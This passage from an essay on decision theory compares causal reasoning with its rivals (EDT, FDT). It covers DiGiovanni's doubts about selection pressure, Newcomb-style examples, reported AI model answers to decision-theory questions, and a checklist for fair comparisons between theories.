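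Some attitude questions measure attitude poorly. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the model Claude Opus 4.7, describes a question about whether a programmer's AI assistant must warn her after noticing that her program will learn to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Opus 4.7 answered "no" four times out of four. That counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT might also see no duty to warn.

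Models that do better on the capability questions also tend to give answers that favor EDT over CDT. In a separate open-ended test in the Kimi study, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered FDT 100 times out of 100. Treating these answers as expert testimony would be rash, because the models learned from human writing, and much of the writing about these problems comes from a forum where one-boxing is popular. The answers also don't show what a model would do with something at stake.

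### Does anything select for the rival theories?

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni argues that there is no clear selection pressure towards CDT's rivals, though he finds one-boxing appealing himself. In his view, one-boxers wouldn't necessarily gather more resources, because a causal reasoner can also commit herself to take one box, or to resist blackmail, in the situations she expects to face. To show that intelligent agents would come to endorse one-boxing because they reason well, we would need a measure of good reasoning that doesn't already assume one side's view, and he thinks we have none.

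DiGiovanni applies the first point to an example from Nate Soares. Alice and Bob know they will be offered one of two deals, chosen at random. Either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. Each does well on average if both always accept, but whoever stands to lose the dollar has no selfish reason to accept once the offer is known. Soares expects FDT-style agents to accept anyway. DiGiovanni replies that causal reasoners could commit to accepting beforehand, when the commitment is worth almost $500,000 to each of them. If they haven't, Bob's acceptance helps him only if Alice's decision is closely tied to his, and nominally following the same theory doesn't guarantee that.

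He also doubts that Newcomb-like problems are common. Topper thinks people face them all the time, because they can partly read each other's intentions. One example is a job candidate whose manner affects both how boldly she behaves and how much the interviewer likes her. DiGiovanni says that if she resolves to be bold before she goes in, the resolution causes her confident manner, so a causal reasoner has good reason to make it. But if she goes in shy, suddenly acting bold can't undo the impression she has already made.

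The best reply to DiGiovanni is that commitments take foresight, as Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out, so a causal reasoner will lose out when she meets a predictor she didn't expect. If she tries to prevent this with a broad commitment to act however she would have wanted to commit in advance, she becomes much like an FDT agent. One commenter told DiGiovanni that causal reasoners must either imitate the rival theories or do worse than agents who follow them.

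DiGiovanni answers that selection favours being the sort of agent whom others treat well *when they observe her*, but not acting that way when nobody could have observed her, since she would then lose something and gain nothing. He allows that the simplest broad rule might nevertheless be the rivals' rule. Whether that rule pays would depend on the size of the prizes and how often predictors really foresee choices. Suppose an agent who has made no commitments always takes one box. If the predictor foresees her choice perfectly, she gains $999,000. If he has filled or emptied the box for unrelated reasons, she loses $1,000. Her habit pays on average if more than one predictor in a thousand really foresees her choice. With smaller prizes it might lose money, and nobody has measured how often agents meet either sort of predictor. I think DiGiovanni is right that the evidence so far shows no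 general selection pressure towards the rival theories, but a causal reasoner who forgets to prepare could still lose a lot.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

Anyone who claims that a rival beats CDT in some game should be able to show that the comparison meets these conditions.

1. Both players have the same information, including equally good information about each other. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten agents who can each pay $1,000 to vote and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. They say that causal reasoners who know that they are all causal reasoners won't vote, unless they already expect the others to. But a causal reasoner votes if she thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand that the other nine all will. If they decide independently, each need only be about 46% likely to vote. The example assumes pessimistic causal reasoners and compares them with FDT agents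 who know that they think alike.

2. Both players have the same chance to commit. In Newcomb's problem, as we saw, a causal reasoner who can sign a contract before the forecast does as well as an FDT agent. If only the FDT agent's policy is in place when the predictor looks, the difference in their winnings may come from the timing. If commitment costs something, the comparison should include the cost.

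3. Both players have the same access to randomness, and the comparison specifies whether the predictor can foresee the result. In matching pennies against a perfect forecaster, a coin he can't foresee helps a player more than any decision theory does.

4. The comparison states the population of opponents, how well they can recognise each type of player and whether they can disguise themselves. In Topper's simulation, the winner changes when a single impostor joins. A score against copies of oneself should stand apart from a score against strangers, because a theory can come first on one and last on the other.
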